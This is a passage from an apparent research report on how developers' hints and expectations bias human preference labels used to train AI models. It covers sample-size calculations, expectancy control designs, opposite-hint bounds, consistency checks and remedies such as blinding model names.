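Labels from one person aren't independent, because a rater who likes warnings will keep choosing answers with warnings. The formula that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies to groups of raters also applies to repeated labels from one rater. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's labels, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,400 labels from 108 raters.

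The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, which a pilot should check. The table shows how much it matters.

| Labels per rater | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 labels, 185 raters | 2,300 labels, 227 raters | 3,000 labels, 297 raters |
| 50 | 3,100 labels, 62 raters | 5,400 labels, 108 raters | 9,200 labels, 185 raters |
| 200 | 7,800 labels, 39 raters | 17,100 labels, 86 raters | 32,600 labels, 164 raters |

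Recruiting more raters and having each label fewer pairs would require fewer labels in total, but ten labels per rater are too few to show whether a hint's effect fades. With 50 labels per rater, the four groups need about 21,600 labels on close pairs. These would cost about $10,800 at 50 cents a label, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in a costing example.

A single hint may produce a rise of less than 5 points. The average gap of 0.13 standard deviations in the economic games was between two opposite hints. If preference raters showed the same gap and responded equally to both hints, each hint would move an even split by only about 2.6 points from neutral. Detecting that shift would take about 20,000 labels per group. The two hint groups would still differ by about 5 points, which 5,400 labels per group would be enough to detect. The main test should therefore compare the opposite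 hints, and comparing each with the neutral group would then indicate which had more influence.

The other comparisons need more labels. Suppose a hint moved choices by 5 points under flat pay and 10 points with the bonus. Confirming that 5-point difference would take about four times as many labels in total as detecting a 5-point effect. A hint strong enough to move an even split to 55% would change fewer labels on a pair that splits 90:10, so detecting its effect there would take about three times as many labels. A project with a limited budget should test for the basic effect first.

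### How can researchers separate an expectation from a real difference?

When a developer tells raters which answers come from its new model, the new model could win because its answers are better, because raters expect them to be better, or both. Psychologists face the same problem when the person collecting the data knows who received a treatment. Rosenthal's solution, the expectancy control design, varies the treatment and the expectation separately, so some data collectors expect an effect in people who weren't treated and others expect no effect in people who were.

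Rosnow and Rosenthal illustrate the design with an experiment by J. R. Burnham, in which 23 experimenters each tested one rat in a T-shaped maze. About half the rats had brain lesions, and the others had undergone sham surgery that left the brain intact. Burnham told each experimenter either that the rat had lesions or that it did not, and for some rats this was false. The figures are average performance scores, and higher scores indicate better learning.

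| Actual state | Labelled "lesioned" | Labelled "unlesioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Lesioned | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| Not lesioned | 48.2 | 58.3 |

An ordinary study would include only correctly labelled rats. Its researchers would find a difference of 11.8 points (58.3 − 46.5) and attribute all of it to the lesions. Across all four groups, the lesions have an average effect of 5.5 points and the label 6.3. These add up to 11.8, so more than half of the apparent damage was associated with the label. The study shows how an ordinary comparison can mix the effects of lesions and labels, but it is weak evidence about how much expectations matter, because each group had only about six rats and most of both effects comes from one group's high score.

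A project comparing a new model with an old one could show half the raters the correct model names and the other half swapped names. Suppose the new model wins 65% of comparisons under its own name and 55% under the old model's name. Its win rate without the influence of names would then be about 60%, with the names shifting it by 5 points in either direction. Swapping names deceives raters, which some developers will want to avoid. They could instead compare raters who see correct names with raters who see none, which gives similar information without deception.

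### What can opposite hints establish?

Raters given a neutral instruction may still have guessed what the developer wants from its advertising, their training examples or a remark in a chat room. De Quidt and colleagues designed their opposite hints for this situation. Each hint is meant to push people in its direction at least as hard as any cue they might already have picked up, so the choices they would make with no expectation at all should lie between the two results.

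Suppose 36% of raters choose the careful painkiller answer when told that plain answers usually win, and 45% choose it when told that careful answers usually win. The plain answer wins in both groups, so the developer can trust that result. If the figures were 46% and 55%, the winner would depend on what raters were told, and it would be safer to record a tie.

The same method can estimate a range for the effect of a new guideline. Suppose opposite hints move the share of careful choices between 37% and 43% under the old guideline, and between 52% and 58% under the new one. The true effect of the change is then between 9 points (52 − 43) and 21 points (58 − 37), even if hidden cues pushed raters in opposite directions under the two guidelines.

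The limits hold only if the deliberate hints are at least as strong as the accidental ones, which nobody can check directly. They also fail if raters who do the opposite of what they think the developer wants outweigh the others. Even a few such raters pull the two results closer together, which makes the labels look less open to influence than they are. A wide range shows that raters are open to influence and sets an upper limit on the bias in the existing labels, but the actual bias could still be zero.

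De Quidt and colleagues suggest a variant for studies with few participants, where participants answer a few questions again at the end with a hint added. A labelling project could do this on the last day of a job and keep the repeated labels out of the training data. But raters who remember their first choices may stick to them, which would make the range too narrow.

### What do repeated and reworded items show?

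Most projects won't run a full experiment for every guideline, so they need routine checks. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving raters the same item again later, rewording an item without changing its meaning, and showing a pair in the opposite order. A rater with a settled view should give much the same answer each time.

In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference. Because they selected cases where the scores differed, these figures don't show how common such inconsistencies are.

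*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how chatbots use what they remember about a user, reports a small test of preference pairs. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Someone who independently picked one of the two responses 80% of the time would also match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

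To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In the pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. In the pair about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% of raters did so, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on both pairs, but only the reactor rewording shifted the group's scores in one direction overall. A hint would have to do the same to bias a reward model.

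Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of their raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half that, about 6.6 points, though they report the full 13.2 as the effect of filtering. Their report that filtering flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts also overstates its effect.

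The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Together, these are 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the two comparisons. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Even that rate is probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

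### Why is inconsistency a poor test for an expectancy effect?

A rater can be inconsistent without having seen a hint, because of tiredness, a misread question, growing experience or a choice between two equally good answers. The measure behind the filtering result is also less direct than a repeat test. For each theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of a rater's scores with the spread in random sets of that rater's other scores. On this measure, a rater who carefully separates harmless questions about self-harm from dangerous ones could look inconsistent, while one who scores everything on the subject near 100 would look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

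A hint can make raters more consistent. Someone who finds two answers equally good and chooses at random will repeat the same choice half the time. Koo and colleagues showed workers false claims about which answer the majority favoured. If such a claim raised this rater's chance of choosing the named answer to 69%, the repeat rate would rise to about 57% (0.69² + 0.31²). A rater who always followed the hint would pass every repeat test. A project that dropped its least consistent raters could therefore remove people who were undecided and keep those who had adopted the developer's prediction. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

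Having raters label the same items twice is much more useful if the instruction changes in between. If raters are merely inconsistent, about as many should switch from the plain answer to the careful one as the reverse. Suppose a new guideline says that careful answers usually win, and 30 raters switch to the careful answer while 10 switch away from it. Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain that difference. A comparison group that repeats the items under the old guideline would show whether practice or the passage of time produces the same change.

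Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, each person rates 2,000 items, so repeating 5% gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. At that rate, a crowd worker who rates 50 pairs would repeat only two or three, so the project could estimate the consistency of the group but not of each worker.

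Agreement between different raters has the same weakness as a repeat test. Two undecided raters will agree on a pair half the time. If the same hint gives each a 69% chance of choosing the careful answer, they will agree about 57% of the time, so a stronger shared bias makes the labels look more reliable. Statistics that correct for chance agreement don't remove this effect. If the project records choices as "left" or "right" and places the answers randomly, each side still gets half the choices, so the correction still assumes 50% agreement by chance and the score rises from 0 to about 0.14. To detect a shared bias, the project needs labels from people who weren't given the hint, such as raters with a different instruction or pharmacists who have never seen the guideline.

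### What would each remedy remove, and at what cost?

A project can start by hiding which model wrote each response, which takes little effort and removes any advantage that comes from the name itself. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators compared 150 pairs of responses labelled only "Response A" and "Response B". But raters may still recognise the new model's answers by their style. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe a similar problem in experiments on anxiety, where a researcher who doesn't know which participants received the anxiety treatment may still notice who seems anxious. A project can check for this by asking some raters to guess which model wrote each response. If they do better than chance, raters can partly identify the models even with the names hidden.

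Neutral wording and balanced examples address cues in the guideline itself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that made different use of personal information, and asked raters for an overall preference without presenting more personalisation as desirable. Worked examples are harder to balance, because a developer who wants more caution can't show it winning only half the time without misrepresenting the policy. Matched examples are a reasonable compromise. In one, a careful answer about painkillers wins because its warning could protect someone with a stomach ulcer. In another, a careful answer about boiling an egg loses because its warnings are useless. Raters learn when a warning matters, and have less reason to conclude that caution usually wins. Writing these examples takes time, and a set of 20 gold pairs can balance only a few features.

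A developer can also keep people with a stake in the result from writing the guideline, choosing the gold answers or answering raters' questions. This prevents many hints, including unintentional ones. The drawback is that the people who understand the policy best would no longer do this work, and would have to explain the policy to the guideline writers without saying which model they expect to win. A small company may have nobody else suited to the work. Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend using many experimenters so that their different expectations can cancel out, but adding more guideline writers wouldn't help at a company where everyone expects the new model to win.

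A developer can't trace a bias to its source without a record of instruction versions, though the record doesn't remove the bias. Each label should carry the version of the guideline and examples that the rater had read, the pay scheme and the date, and the project should save any answers that staff gave in chat. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests looking for sudden changes in labels around guideline updates. Such a change is hard to interpret if new prompts or a new model arrived in the same week. Sending each update to a random half of the raters first would separate its effect from those other changes. The drawback is a week or so of labels made under two sets of rules, which would be awkward where guidelines change every week.

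A project could mix framings by giving half the raters a hint in one direction and half a hint in the other, in the hope that the effects cancel. On an evenly matched pair, the effects would cancel if both hints were equally strong. But in the dictator game, only the hint to give more had a clear effect, so an equal mix of the two would have raised average giving from 31.3% of the money to 35.0%. It is safer to use opposite hints on a small random sample of raters to measure the effect, and leave hints out of the instructions for everyone whose labels will train the model.
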